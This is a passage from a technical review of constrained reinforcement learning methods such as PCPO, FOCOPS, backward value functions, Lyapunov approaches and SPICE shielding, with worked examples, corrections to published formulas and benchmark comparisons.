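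With the same linear and quadratic approximations as CPO, both steps fit into one formula. Let θ stand for the policy's parameters, g for the direction in which reward rises fastest, a for the direction in which cost rises fastest, and b for the current cost minus the limit. H is the matrix that describes how the KL divergence grows as the parameters change. The new parameters are

θ + ηH⁻¹g − max(0, (η·aᵀH⁻¹g + b) / (aᵀL⁻¹a)) · L⁻¹a, with η = √(2δ / (gᵀH⁻¹g)).

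The second term is the reward step. The numerator in the third term is the predicted excess over the limit after that step. If it is negative, PCPO makes no further change. Otherwise, it moves the policy back just enough to remove the excess. The matrix L determines what "nearest" means: distance is measured by KL divergence if L = H, and as ordinary distance between parameters if L is the identity matrix.

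As printed, the paper's projection step omits the factor 1/(1 − γ) from the predicted change in cost, although the proof includes it. With γ = 0.995, the omission would make the predicted change 200 times too small.

A made-up example with a two-parameter policy shows how PCPO and CPO differ. Let g = (0.6, 0.8), a = (1, 0) and δ = 0.5, and let H and L both be the identity matrix, so the trust region has a radius of 1.

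| Current cost | Algorithm | Step | Length | Predicted cost afterwards | Predicted change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 below the limit | CPO | (0.20, 0.98) | 1.0 | At the limit | +0.90 |
| 0.2 below the limit | PCPO | (0.20, 0.80) | 0.8 | At the limit | +0.76 |
| 1.5 above the limit | CPO | (−1.00, 0) | 1.0 | 0.5 above | −0.60 |
| 1.5 above the limit | PCPO | (−1.50, 0.80) | 1.7 | At the limit | −0.26 |

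When PCPO starts from a safe policy, it gives up some reward because the projection leaves the new policy inside the trust region and PCPO doesn't use the remaining distance. When it starts from an unsafe policy, it appears to do better on both reward and cost, but only because it steps outside the trust region, where the linear prediction of cost is least reliable.

Yang and colleagues' two theorems reflect this. If the current policy is within the limit, PCPO has the same bound as CPO. If it is over the limit by b, the step size δ in the bound becomes

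δ + b² / (2aᵀH⁻¹a).

The permitted excess therefore grows with the current violation, and the guarantee is weakest for the policies that violate the constraint most. Both theorems apply only to the version that measures distance by KL divergence. They are also approximate, because the proofs treat the divergence as symmetric between the old and new policies, which is nearly true only for small updates.

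### PCPO's experiments

Yang and colleagues used four tasks. Two were the circle and apple-gathering tasks from the CPO paper, each with a point robot and with Ant. The other two were traffic control tasks. In Grid, the agent operates traffic lights and should not keep any light red for more than seven seconds in a row. In Bottleneck, it steers a group of autonomous vehicles through a merge and should not slow human drivers down for more than ten seconds.

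They report that PCPO had on average 3.5 times fewer constraint violations than the best earlier methods and earned about 15% more reward. They measure violations as total undiscounted cost, so even cost within the limit seems to count. The differences vary widely between tasks. At equal reward, CPO had 66 times as many violations as PCPO in the point robot's circle task, 15 times as many in its apple-gathering task, and 5.4 times as many in Bottleneck.

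Yang and colleagues made two choices that put CPO at a disadvantage. They left out its learned safety margin, and they gave every algorithm a step size of 0.0001, a hundredth of what Achiam and colleagues had used. When CPO is too far over the limit, it can move back only as far as the trust region allows, so this setting makes each recovery step ten times shorter. PCPO's projection has no such restriction. The disadvantage probably matters most in the two traffic tasks, where the limit is 0 and any policy with a cost is in violation. The experiments show that PCPO recovers faster at this step size, but a comparison at CPO's usual setting might give a different result.

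The small step size also doesn't make the theorems informative, because the permitted excess is still about 560 times ε for the robots and about 14,000 times ε in the traffic tasks, where γ is 0.999.

The Grid results also show how much the numerical approximations matter. PCPO with KL projection had more violations there than TRPO, which ignores the constraint. Yang and colleagues traced this to stopping the conjugate gradient method after 10 iterations. The matrix H was so badly conditioned that the computed correction pointed in the wrong direction. With 20 iterations, the direction was more accurate and the violations decreased. The version that projects by ordinary distance doesn't need H for its correction. It tended to have fewer violations on the harder tasks, although its reward fluctuated more.

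### FOCOPS: find the best policy, then imitate it

Zhang and colleagues avoid the matrix altogether. They first set the neural network aside and look for the best policy that could exist within the trust region and the predicted cost limit, if every probability in every state could take any value. This problem has a neat solution:

π*(a | s) = π(a | s) · exp( (A(s, a) − νA_C(s, a)) / λ ) / Z(s).

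Here π is the current policy, A is the reward advantage and A_C is the cost advantage. Z(s) scales the probabilities so they add up to 1, and ν sets how heavily cost counts against reward. A large λ keeps π* close to the current policy, while a λ near 0 puts almost all the probability on the best action.

Suppose that in some state the robot cuts a corner half the time and goes wide the other half. Cutting the corner has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 2, and going wide has −1 and −2. With λ = 1.5, the value Zhang and colleagues use for most of their experiments, the solution depends on ν as follows:

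- If ν = 0, cost doesn't count, and the robot cuts the corner 79% of the time.
- If ν = 0.5, reward and cost cancel out, and the policy stays at 50%.
- If ν = 1, the robot cuts the corner only 21% of the time.

The neural network usually can't reproduce π* exactly, so FOCOPS trains it to minimise its average KL divergence from π* over the states in the current data, using ordinary gradient descent on small batches. FOCOPS ignores any state in which the network has already moved more than δ from the old policy, and it stops training for the round once the average divergence from the old policy exceeds δ. Because it needs only first derivatives, FOCOPS is much simpler to program than CPO or PCPO.

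In theory, λ and ν have exact optimal values in every round, but finding them requires Z(s), which is impractical to compute for large problems. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep λ fixed and adjust ν by

ν ← ν + α(J_C − h), kept between 0 and a maximum,

where α is a learning rate. This is the usual rule of a Lagrangian method. To derive it, they assume that the average cost advantage under π* is about zero because π* is close to the current policy. The shift in that average is how a policy's cost changes in the first place, so the rule responds to the cost the agent has just incurred and doesn't anticipate the effect of the coming update.

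In FOCOPS, the CPO bound applies only to the π* calculated with the optimal λ and ν. The robot runs a network trained to match a different π*, calculated with a fixed λ and an approximate ν. Zhang and colleagues call their bound approximate, and they don't prove a limit on how much the network's errors in matching π* can increase the cost.

### FOCOPS's experiments

The first experiments gave six simulated robots a speed limit, set at half the speed of an unconstrained agent. The table gives the final reward for three of the four methods, with the cost in brackets, averaged over ten runs:

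| Robot | Cost limit | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103.1 | 1,406 (100.3) | 1,586 (107.8) | 1,830 (102.8) |
| HalfCheetah | 152.0 | 1,471 (150.1) | 1,622 (164.9) | 1,612 (152.4) |
| Hopper | 82.8 | 1,167 (80.4) | 750 (87.6) | 1,953 (81.8) |
| Humanoid | 20.1 | 3,953 (15.8) | 4,062 (19.2) | 4,530 (18.6) |
| Swimmer | 24.5 | 20.3 (23.9) | 21.2 (28.6) | 31.9 (25.3) |
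| Walker | 81.9 | 1,040 (78.1) | 1,153 (80.8) | 2,486 (81.3) |

FOCOPS earned the most reward on five of the six robots. On HalfCheetah, TRPO-Lagrangian earned slightly more but exceeded the limit by almost 9%. PPO-Lagrangian earned less than FOCOPS on every robot. FOCOPS also earned the most reward in the circle task. With Ant, it earned 966, compared with 637 for PPO-Lagrangian and 391 for CPO, and all three had a cost of about 50, which was the limit.

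For someone who puts safety first, CPO looks better than Zhang and colleagues' summary suggests. It was the only one of the four methods with an average cost below the limit on all six robots. FOCOPS was slightly over on HalfCheetah and about 3% over on Swimmer. These are final costs, so they don't show violations earlier in training. In Ma and colleagues' runs on HalfCheetah, FOCOPS exceeded the limit in a fifth of its training episodes.

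A policy chosen for deployment because it met the cost limit in training can exceed that limit when tested again. For each robot, Zhang and colleagues also took the run with the highest reward among those that met the limit at the end of training, and tested its policy on ten new random seeds. The FOCOPS policies had average costs above the limit on Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, though the excess was clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty only on Humanoid. Some increase is expected, because the runs that met the limit include some whose measured cost was low by luck.

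FOCOPS is not very sensitive to its settings. Removing the maximum on ν lowered performance by 0.3% on average, and other values of λ lowered it by 7.4%.

Zhang and colleagues did not run PCPO. They object that both of its steps need second-order approximations and that its published results don't consistently beat CPO's. Yang and colleagues had claimed comparable or better performance in all cases.

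### What later comparisons found

In the 2019 Safety Gym study, Ray and colleagues found that CPO was much worse than TRPO-Lagrangian at staying within limits. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on their speed-limit tasks, where TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on four robots and CPO exceeded it on none. The type of cost may explain the difference. A robot's speed gives a cost at every step, so the expected total is easy to estimate from a modest sample. Collisions with hazards are rarer and depend on where the robot goes, so CPO is likely to predict them less accurately.

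Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, tested CPO, PCPO and FOCOPS together with eight other methods and their own. CSPO is a Lagrangian method with an extra correction that acts only while the policy is over the limit. The correction is stronger where the cost responds weakly to changes in the policy's parameters and gentler where it responds strongly, to avoid overshooting. They used nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with a limit of 25 per episode and 10 million training steps. The table gives results from the last 100 of 500 training epochs on two of the tasks, over five runs, with the highest and lowest quarters of the results left out:

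| Method | Humanoid: return | Humanoid: cost | Point Goal: return | Point Goal: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6,213 | 18.3 | 22.6 | 26.9 |
| PCPO | 4,706 | 14.7 | 19.8 | 27.1 |
| FOCOPS | 5,296 | 26.7 | 15.6 | 30.8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 6,415 | 25.5 | 21.8 | 22.0 |
| CSPO | 6,497 | 18.0 | 23.8 | 23.7 |

CPO, the oldest of the three trust-region methods, earned the most reward among them on both tasks, and on Humanoid it was also well within the limit. PCPO earned less than CPO on Ant and Hopper too, with 1,729 compared with 3,056 on Ant. It was safer than CPO on Hopper, with a cost of 22.5 compared with 28.1. These results support Zhang and colleagues' objection to PCPO.

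FOCOPS also did poorly in these results, breaking the limit on Humanoid, Swimmer, Car Goal and Point Goal. The exception was HalfCheetah, where it had a return of 2,871 at a cost of 20.3, well ahead of CSPO's return of 2,008. The results for CPO fit the explanation based on the type of cost. CPO met the limit on Ant and Humanoid but exceeded it on three of the four navigation tasks, with a cost as high as 33.3.

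Belouadah and colleagues also measured how long a policy stayed over the limit. On Point Goal, FOCOPS took 21 epochs on average to get back under it, PPO-Lagrangian 7 and CSPO 3. An epoch has 20,000 steps, so the FOCOPS robot stayed over its limit for an average of more than 400,000 steps at a time. Its recovery time varied widely between runs, however, and on Humanoid it recovered slightly faster than PPO-Lagrangian. FOCOPS may have been slower on Point Goal partly because its learning rate for the cost weight was 0.01, compared with 0.035 for PPO-Lagrangian.

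CSPO's lead deserves some caution because Belouadah and colleagues proposed CSPO themselves and chose one of its parameters separately for walking and for navigation. They had less reason to favor CPO over PCPO or FOCOPS, so the order of those three is more trustworthy, though it still comes from one set of implementations and five runs per task.

The comparison also included C-TRPO, a 2025 algorithm by Milosevic, Müller and Scherf that builds the cost limit into the trust region. It adds a term to the KL divergence to measure how far an update would change the expected cost relative to the limit, so the region contains only policies predicted to be safe. C-TRPO met the limit on all five walking and swimming tasks but exceeded it on three of the four navigation tasks, as CPO did. Its trust region still depends on cost estimates from the old policy's data, and changing the region's shape doesn't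 correct errors in those estimates.

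## Satija et al. 2020: constraining cost at every state with backward value functions

PCPO and FOCOPS check a new policy's predicted total cost over a whole episode. But a robot chooses one action at a time, and the total gives little guidance about any particular choice. For example, driving through a wet patch may be acceptable if the robot has incurred no cost so far, but not if it has nearly reached its limit. Satija and colleagues therefore turn the limit on the episode into a condition on every state, which uses the backward value function to estimate the cost the robot has incurred by the time it reaches that state.

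### Estimating the cost so far

In a made-up example, a robot drives through a building with a cost limit of 5. It first crosses either carpet, which costs 3, or bare floor, which costs nothing. Both routes lead to a junction, where it takes either a shortcut through a hazard, which costs 4, or a clear path, which costs nothing. The current policy chooses the carpet with probability 1/3 and the hazard with probability 1/4, so its expected total cost is 1 + 1 = 2.

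An ordinary Markov chain gives the probability of each next state. The backward Markov chain gives the probability of each previous state. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a robot now in state x came from state x′ is

P_b(x′ | x) = η(x′) · P(x | x′) / η(x),

where P(x | x′) is the chance that the policy leads from x′ to x in one step, and η is the share of time that the policy spends in each state. A robot at the junction came over the carpet with probability 1/3. The backward value function averages over these possible pasts:

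V_b(x) = c(x) + average of V_b(x′) over the previous states x′,

where c(x) is the cost of state x itself. At the junction, V_b is 0 + 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 0 = 1.

The algorithm can learn V_b without computing P_b, because an episode read from end to start is a sample from the backward chain. It therefore doesn't need the transition probabilities or η, which appear in the formula for P_b and are unknown to the robot. Whenever the robot moves from x′ to x, the algorithm shifts its estimate of V_b(x) slightly towards c(x) + V_b(x′). Model-free methods learn ordinary value functions by the same rule, but with the next state in place of the previous one. The data must come from the current policy, because records from an older policy that always took the carpet would give an estimate of 3 instead of 1 for the cost so far at the junction.

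### The condition at each state

Write V_f(x) for the ordinary cost value function, the expected cost from x onwards. Both V_f and V_b include the cost of x, so their sum counts it twice. The condition is

V_b(x) + V_f(x) − c(x) ≤ d₀,

where d₀ is the limit. The left side is the expected cost of a whole episode, given that it passes through x. In the building it works out as follows:

| State | Cost of the state | Expected cost so far | Expected cost from here on | Expected cost of the episode |
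|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Carpet | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Bare floor | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Junction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Hazard | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Clear path | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every state is within the limit of 5. At the start, the condition is the same as the original constraint on expected total cost, but at the other states it adds further requirements. If the limit were 3, the policy would still satisfy the original constraint, since its expected cost is 2, but it would violate the condition at both the carpet and the hazard.

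To improve the policy, the algorithm looks for the action probabilities in each state that promise the most reward, subject to

V_b(x) − c(x) + Σₐ π(a | x) · Q_C(x, a) ≤ d₀.

Here Q_C is the old policy's cost action-value. The robot can use this condition to judge a single choice, but the calculation assumes that the robot's behaviour everywhere else stays the same.

That assumption can fail badly. Suppose the carpet and the hazard both save time, so the update favors using them more. At the start, always taking the carpet has a predicted total cost of 3 + 1 = 4. At the junction, always taking the hazard has a predicted total cost of 1 + 4 = 5. Both changes pass, but a policy that makes both has a total cost of 7 in every episode. The check at the start relied on the robot usually taking the clear path later, and the check at the junction relied on it usually having come over bare floor.

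### How small an update has to be

Satija and colleagues' feasibility theorem deals with this by requiring small updates. If the current policy is feasible, the next one is too, provided that in every state the total variation distance between their action probabilities is at most

(d₀ − V) / (2 · D_max · T²).

V is the current policy's expected total cost, D_max is the highest possible cost of a step, and T is the length of an episode.

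In their gridworld, the limit is 20, the maximum cost is 10 and an episode lasts up to 200 steps. If the current policy has an expected cost of 10, the permitted distance is

(20 − 10) / (2 × 10 × 200²) = 0.0000125.

Raising the probability of an action from 50% to 90% would take at least 32,000 updates at this rate. The step also shrinks as the policy's expected cost approaches the limit. It is a tenth as large at an expected cost of 19, and zero at 20. Since the best policy's expected cost is often equal to the limit, learning would become very slow as the policy neared the best one.

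Any update this small is safe. If two policies differ by at most ε in every state, their random choices can be paired so that they pick different actions with probability at most ε per step. After t steps, their paths have separated with probability at most tε. The expected cost over the episode therefore rises by at most D_max · ε · T²/2. With the largest ε that the theorem allows, this is a quarter of the remaining margin. In the gridworld, the expected cost could rise from 10 to at most 12.5, even if the update were chosen to maximize it. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the condition at each state or on backward value functions. Those matter when the steps are larger, but the theorem doesn't cover such steps. The trust-region bound behind CPO is likewise informative only for very small changes.

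Another theorem states that the reward never falls from one policy to the next. The usual argument is that the old policy is one of the candidates, so the best candidate can't be worse. This requires the old policy to meet the condition in every state, which a feasible policy may not do.

Satija and colleagues admit that the final policy may be suboptimal. The building example shows one reason. If the carpet and the hazard each save a minute and the limit on expected cost is 5, the best policy always takes the carpet and takes the hazard half the time, saving 1.5 minutes on average. But episodes that pass through the hazard then cost 7, so this policy breaks the condition there. The best policies that meet the condition in every state they visit save only one minute, by always using one of the two and never the other.

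### The Lyapunov-based alternative

Satija and colleagues compare their method with one that also works state by state. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, borrow an idea from control theory, where a Lyapunov function tracks a quantity such as energy that a stable system keeps losing. Here the function L assigns each state a budget for the rest of the episode. It has to satisfy

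c(x) + average of L(next state) ≤ L(x), and L(start) ≤ d₀.

The cost of the current state plus the average budget at the next state must not exceed the current budget. Adding up these inequalities over an episode shows that any policy that satisfies them has an expected total cost of at most d₀.

To construct L, Chow and colleagues start with a feasible policy and distribute the part of the limit it leaves unused. One option is to divide this equally over the expected number of steps. In the building, the policy leaves 3 unused over four steps, so each step gets an extra allowance of 0.75. The budget is 5 at the start and 2.5 at the junction. The inequalities then allow the robot to take the carpet up to 58% of the time and the hazard up to 44% of the time. If the robot raises both probabilities to their maximum in one update, its expected cost is 3.5, which is under the limit.

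Satija and colleagues' condition let both probabilities rise to 100%, while their theorem would allow each to change by only about 2 percentage points. The Lyapunov method needs no restriction on step size because its budgets allow for changes in all states at once. Chow and colleagues prove that, when the transition probabilities are known, every update of a feasible policy yields another feasible policy that earns at least as much reward.

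This requires extra computation. The exact version solves a small linear program for every state in every round. The learned version trains an extra network to predict how many steps remain, then fits the policy to the solutions. The review *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) describes backward value functions as a way to avoid the excessive computation that CPO and the Lyapunov methods require.

### Correcting one action at a time

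For robots with continuous actions, Satija and colleagues use a safety layer, a final stage that adjusts the policy's proposed action. The idea comes from *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018). That paper's layer uses a linear model of how the next safety reading depends on the action to pick the action closest to the proposed one that keeps the reading within bounds. In a task where a spaceship flies down a corridor, the layer intervened less often as training went on, because the policy learned to avoid the walls by itself.

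That layer handles limits on a single step. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, extended it to limits on whole episodes by using the Lyapunov inequalities as the bound. Satija and colleagues use their own condition instead. Let a₀ be the proposed action, and let

e = V_b(x) + Q_C(x, a₀) − c(x) − d₀

be the predicted excess over the limit. If g is the direction in which Q_C rises fastest as the action changes, the corrected action is

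a₀ − max(0, e / gᵀg) · g.

Suppose the predicted excess is 1 and each extra unit of speed adds 4 to the expected cost, while steering has no effect. The layer then lowers the speed by 0.25 and leaves the steering unchanged. The formula takes almost no time to compute, but it relies on a linear approximation of the cost as a function of the action. Where the current action hardly affects the cost, g is close to zero and the formula produces a huge correction, far beyond the range in which the approximation is accurate.

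The theorem assumes a feasible policy, so it doesn't apply when the policy is over the limit. The algorithm then makes a recovery update, which ignores the reward and only lowers the cost. CPO and the 2019 Lyapunov method have similar fallback rules.

### What the experiments found

In the gridworld, an agent has to reach a goal on the other side, and each pit it passes through adds 10 to the episode's cost. The limit of 20 therefore allows two pits per episode on average. Satija and colleagues ran this task with 20 random seeds and robot tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator with 10. In both settings, they compared their method with the Lyapunov-based method. They present the results as evidence that their method works with deep neural networks as well as on small grids.

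Some runs got stuck in infeasible states in Point-Circle, the point robot's version of the circle task from the CPO paper. A recovery update can lower the cost only if the cost estimates point in the right direction, and the theory doesn't guarantee that the policy will ever get back under the limit.

Satija and colleagues concede three gaps between their theory and these experiments:

- **Stationarity.** The backward chain assumes that the share of time spent in each state has settled down. In short episodes that always begin in the same place, the likely states depend on how many steps have passed, and every policy update changes them again.
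- **Discounting.** The sum of past and future cost equals the episode's total only if all steps count equally. If both value functions discount, they do so from the current state, so a cost ten steps ago has the same weight as one ten steps ahead. A discounted CMDP limit instead counts from the start of the episode.
- **The initial policy.** The theorem needs a feasible policy to begin with, but the experiments start from a random one.

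Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024) later ran both methods on a harder gridworld in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, with unfavourable results for backward value functions. The 2023 preprint, *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, describes an 8 by 8 grid where each pit had a cost between 1 and 1.5 and the limit was 2, so the agent could pass through only one pit. The short route to the goal had a high cost, and the safe route was much longer.

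Averaged over five runs, the method with backward value functions converged last and never got its cost under the limit. The Lyapunov method earned more reward than any other safe method, but its cost was more than twice the limit. In Chow and colleagues' own gridworld tests in 2018, once the Lyapunov algorithm found a safe policy, all later policies were safe too. The proof behind the method assumes exact cost values, and a limit of one pit leaves little room for estimation errors. Jiang and colleagues' two algorithms met the limit after 1,000 episodes. They designed this grid to be challenging and were promoting their own method, so the size of the gap may differ on other tasks.

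### Remembering the cost instead of estimating it

Jiang and colleagues blame the poor results on estimated costs. A robot can instead keep a running total of the cost it has incurred. In the building, the backward value at the junction is 1, but every robot arrives there having incurred either 3 or 0. If the policy takes the running total as an extra input, the robot can use the hazard after bare floor, for a total of 4, and avoid it after carpet. Every episode then stays within the limit of 5.

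Jiang and colleagues add the running total of cost to the state and subtract a penalty from the reward only in episodes that exceed the limit. A Lagrangian method penalises cost in every episode, which also lowers the score of safe behaviour. In an example adapted from theirs, a robot chooses between two routes under a cost limit of 4. The first has a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, and the second has a reward of 3 and a cost of 3. A Lagrangian method prefers the second route only when the weight on cost is above 2.5. With Jiang and colleagues' penalty, a weight just above 1 is enough. They also prove that a large enough weight always leads to a policy whose expected cost is within the limit. The drawback is that their method is more cautious than a limit on average cost requires. If the limit of 4 applied to average cost, the robot could take the first route half the time, for an average reward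 of 5.5 instead of 3.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies*, build on backward value functions more directly. They learn the whole distribution of the cost so far, rather than only its average, again from ordinary forward data. The policy then receives the rank of its actual cost so far in that distribution. A rank of 0.9 means that the robot has incurred more cost than it does on 90% of its visits to the same state.

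They test the value of this extra input in a small artificial environment with a limit of 15, where they can search for the best policy directly:

| What the limit of 15 applies to | Best reward without the cost so far | Best reward with it |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of all episodes | 15.00 | 15.00 |
| Average cost of the worst half | 12.07 | 14.40 |
| Average cost of the worst tenth | 9.40 | 13.93 |

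Knowing the cost so far doesn't help when the limit is on average cost. This agrees with an older theorem, cited by Chow and colleagues, that some policy based only on the current state is optimal for such a problem. So the lack of memory doesn't explain why the method of Satija and colleagues can end up with a suboptimal policy. Memory helps when the limit applies to the worst episodes, because the robot can be more careful only in episodes where bad luck has already raised the cost.

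The results on larger tasks are mixed. In Safety Gym's Point Goal and Car Goal tasks, Yang, Jin and colleagues' algorithm met the cost limit of 25 in all six settings they tried, but its average reward was negative in five of them, as low as −28.8 on Car Goal. These tasks reward progress towards the goal, so the robot seems to have stayed safe largely by keeping away from it. Their feasibility theorem is also approximate and, like Satija and colleagues', becomes accurate only as the policy updates become very small.

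In another approach, *Saute RL* (2022), Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues add the unused part of the safety limit to the state and aim to keep every episode within the limit. The agent's reward drops sharply once the limit is used up. Yang, Jin and colleagues found the method sensitive to the size of this drop. On a simulated drone, two of three settings led to a violation in every test episode. The third led to none, but its reward was −128, compared with −28 for their own algorithm, which also had no violations.

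Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, use a budget to rule out actions before the agent considers their reward. Their method learns from a fixed data set, such as records of ship movements in the Singapore Strait, where trial and error would be unacceptable. The agent may take an action only if the lowest expected cost that any policy could achieve after it fits within the remaining budget. This lowest cost doesn't depend on the policy being learned, so changing the agent's behaviour elsewhere can't invalidate the check. In the building, a robot that has taken the carpet has a budget of 2 left at the junction, so it may not enter the hazard, and the total of 7 can't occur.

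Subtracting each cost from the budget works if the environment is deterministic, but Brahmanage and Kumar point out that it fails if outcomes are random. Suppose the remaining budget is 1 and an action costs 3 one time in three and otherwise nothing. Its expected cost is 1, so the rule allows it. If the action does cost 3, the budget falls to −2 and no further action is allowed. For random environments, they therefore track a different quantity and show that this is enough to keep the expected cost within the limit.

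## Checking each action against the model before it is taken

Before considering reward, Brahmanage and Kumar's agent rules out actions that would exceed its safety budget, so the safety check doesn't depend on the policy it is learning. In two other methods, a policy proposes an action and a separate procedure uses a transition model to decide whether to allow it. SPICE, by Anderson and colleagues, learns this model, while statistical model predictive shielding is given one.

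### SPICE: working backwards from the safety limit

SPICE collects its first ten episodes with a random policy and no shield. It then fits a piecewise linear transition model to the data and trains the policy on 70 simulated episodes in that model. It refits the model after every ten real episodes. From the second round on, a shield checks every action before the robot takes it.

An action passes the check if the robot can follow it with further actions that keep it out of unsafe states for H steps in total. In the main experiments, H is 5. To make this search fast, the shield replaces the learned model near the current state with a single linear formula:

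next state = Ax + Bu + c + Δ.

Here x is the state and u is the action. The matrices A and B and the vector c come from the learned model. Δ is an unknown error, and each of its entries lies between −ε and ε.

The shield then works in three steps:

1. It writes down the requirement that all H future states are safe.
2. It replaces the last state in this requirement with the linear formula, using the worst possible error. It repeats this for the state before that, and so on, until only the current state and the H actions remain.
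3. Among all action sequences that meet the resulting condition, it finds the one whose first action is closest to the proposed action. The robot takes that first action, and the shield starts again at the next step.

The condition from step 2 is the weakest precondition, an idea that Edsger Dijkstra developed for computer programs. It is the least restrictive condition on the inputs that still guarantees the required output.

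Anderson and colleagues illustrate this with a car whose speed must not exceed 1. It is now driving at 0.9. Each step adds 0.1 times the acceleration to the speed, with an error of at most 0.01. For a horizon of two steps, the conditions are

0.9 + 0.1a₀ + 0.01 ≤ 1 and 0.9 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ + 0.02 ≤ 1,

which simplify to a₀ ≤ 0.9 and a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.8. If the policy proposes an acceleration of 1, the shield lowers it to 0.8, according to the paper. That is correct only if the car can't brake. If it can, an acceleration of 0.9 followed by −0.1 meets both conditions, and 0.9 is closer to the proposed value.

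Linear conditions can describe only a convex region, and the safe floor around an obstacle isn't convex, so SPICE covers it with several overlapping convex pieces. With three pieces and five steps, there are 243 ways to assign a piece to each step, but SPICE considers only the three in which the robot stays in the same piece throughout. The robot can therefore change pieces only where two of them overlap. This rules out some safe plans but doesn't admit any unsafe ones.

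### What the guarantee requires

The safety theorem assumes that, for every state and action, the real next state differs from the model's prediction by more than ε with probability less than δ_M. It also assumes that the linear formula, with its error band, covers the model's predictions everywhere the robot could go within H steps. The state after i steps is then safe with probability at least

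(1 − δ_M)^i.

As long as every prediction so far has been accurate to within ε, the worst-case calculation covers what actually happened. Each further step multiplies the probability that all predictions have been this accurate by at least 1 − δ_M.

Anderson and colleagues state the theorem only for the H steps of the horizon. With δ_M = 0.001 and H = 5, the bound is 99.5%. Extending it to more steps lowers it to 90% after 100 steps, 82% after 200 and 37% after 1,000. Guaranteeing 95% over 200 steps would require a δ_M of at most 0.00026, or about one bad prediction in 3,900.

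The paper also gives a formula for how accurate the model must be to achieve a safety level δ over the horizon:

δ_M < 1 − (1 − δ) / exp(H − 1).

This can't be right. With H = 5 and δ = 0.05, it would allow the model to be wrong 98% of the time. The theorem requires (1 − δ_M)^(H−1) ≥ 1 − δ for the state after H − 1 steps, and solving this for δ_M gives

δ_M ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/(H−1)).

For the same numbers, the model can be wrong at most 1.27% of the time. Covering the fifth step as well lowers this limit to 1.02%.

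A more serious problem is that the robot may have no safe action to choose. The theorem in the main text requires only that the robot starts in a safe state. But a robot driving at full speed one metre from a wall is still in a safe state, and even a perfect model can't prevent the crash. The appendix adds the missing assumption, "realizable safety", that some sequence of actions exists along which the shield can always find a safe plan.

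Even this assumption is too weak, because the shield may choose a different sequence of actions. Suppose a robot can turn right into an open hall or left towards a wall, and after turning left it can stay safe for five steps at most. The shield looks five steps ahead, so it allows the left turn. One step later, only four safe steps remain, and no action passes the check. The assumption still holds, because the robot could have turned right. For the proof to work, a safe plan has to exist at every state the shield leads to.

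When no plan passes, SPICE switches to a simple backup controller, which Anderson and colleagues admit can't always keep the robot safe. Their claim that violations occur only when the model is wrong is therefore too strong. They identify two sources of error, the first being policies that are unsafe even according to the model. SPICE does remove most of this error, but only within its planning horizon.

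### The alternative: a pessimistic critic

The main method they compare against in their experiments comes from *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020). It filters actions with a cost action-value, called a safety critic, instead of a transition model. The critic estimates the probability that the agent will eventually fail after taking a given action.

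They train the critic to overestimate this probability. An extra term in the training objective raises the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the recorded data. The two effects roughly cancel for actions the robot has often tried, while new actions look more dangerous than they otherwise would.

Before each step, the agent draws actions from its policy until the critic's estimate for one of them is at or below the threshold

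(1 − γ) · (χ − recent failure rate),

where χ is the permitted probability of failure per episode. With γ = 0.99, χ = 3% and a recent failure rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.0002. If the recent rate is above 3%, the threshold is negative and no valid probability can pass.

In practice, Bharadhwaj and colleagues draw 100 actions. They take the one with the lowest estimate among those that pass, or the lowest of all if none passes. Either way, this is the action with the lowest estimate of the 100, so the threshold as they describe it has no effect on what the agent does.

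The policy update follows CPO, and so does the guarantee. With high probability, the new policy's chance of failure is at most

χ + sampling error − D/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)².

The last term is CPO's permitted excess, where δ is the step size and ε is the largest average cost advantage in any state. D is the critic's average overestimate of the cost advantage, so a pessimistic critic tightens the bound. But with δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, D would have to be 14 times ε to cancel the last term. An overestimate of a probability can't exceed 1, so ε would have to be below about 0.07.

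Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, including a robot arm pushing a block without toppling it and a four-legged robot learning to walk. They report failure rates up to 50% lower than those of earlier methods, with similar or better rewards. CPO also eventually came close to zero failures, but took longer.

Even with χ = 0, there were quite a few failures early in training, because the critic was still inaccurate.

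### SPICE on ten benchmarks

Anderson and colleagues compared SPICE with CPO and with a version of SPICE that uses a conservative critic in place of the shield. They wrote this version themselves because the original code wasn't available. They trained each method on each task from nine random seeds, for at most 48 hours per run, and counted safety violations during training:

| Task | SPICE | Critic version | CPO |
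|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 6 | 2,389 | 2,374 |
| Obstacle | 2 | 124 | 708 |
| Pendulum | 1,211 | 2,610 | 1,933 |
| Road, 2D | 41 | 64 | 103 |
| Noisy road, 2D | 31 | 37 | 286 |
| Obstacle 2 | 1,861 | 1,773 | 5,592 |
| Car racing | 1,169 | 1,047 | 2,047 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 286 | 137 | 684 |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 4,607 | 8,181 | 13,727 |

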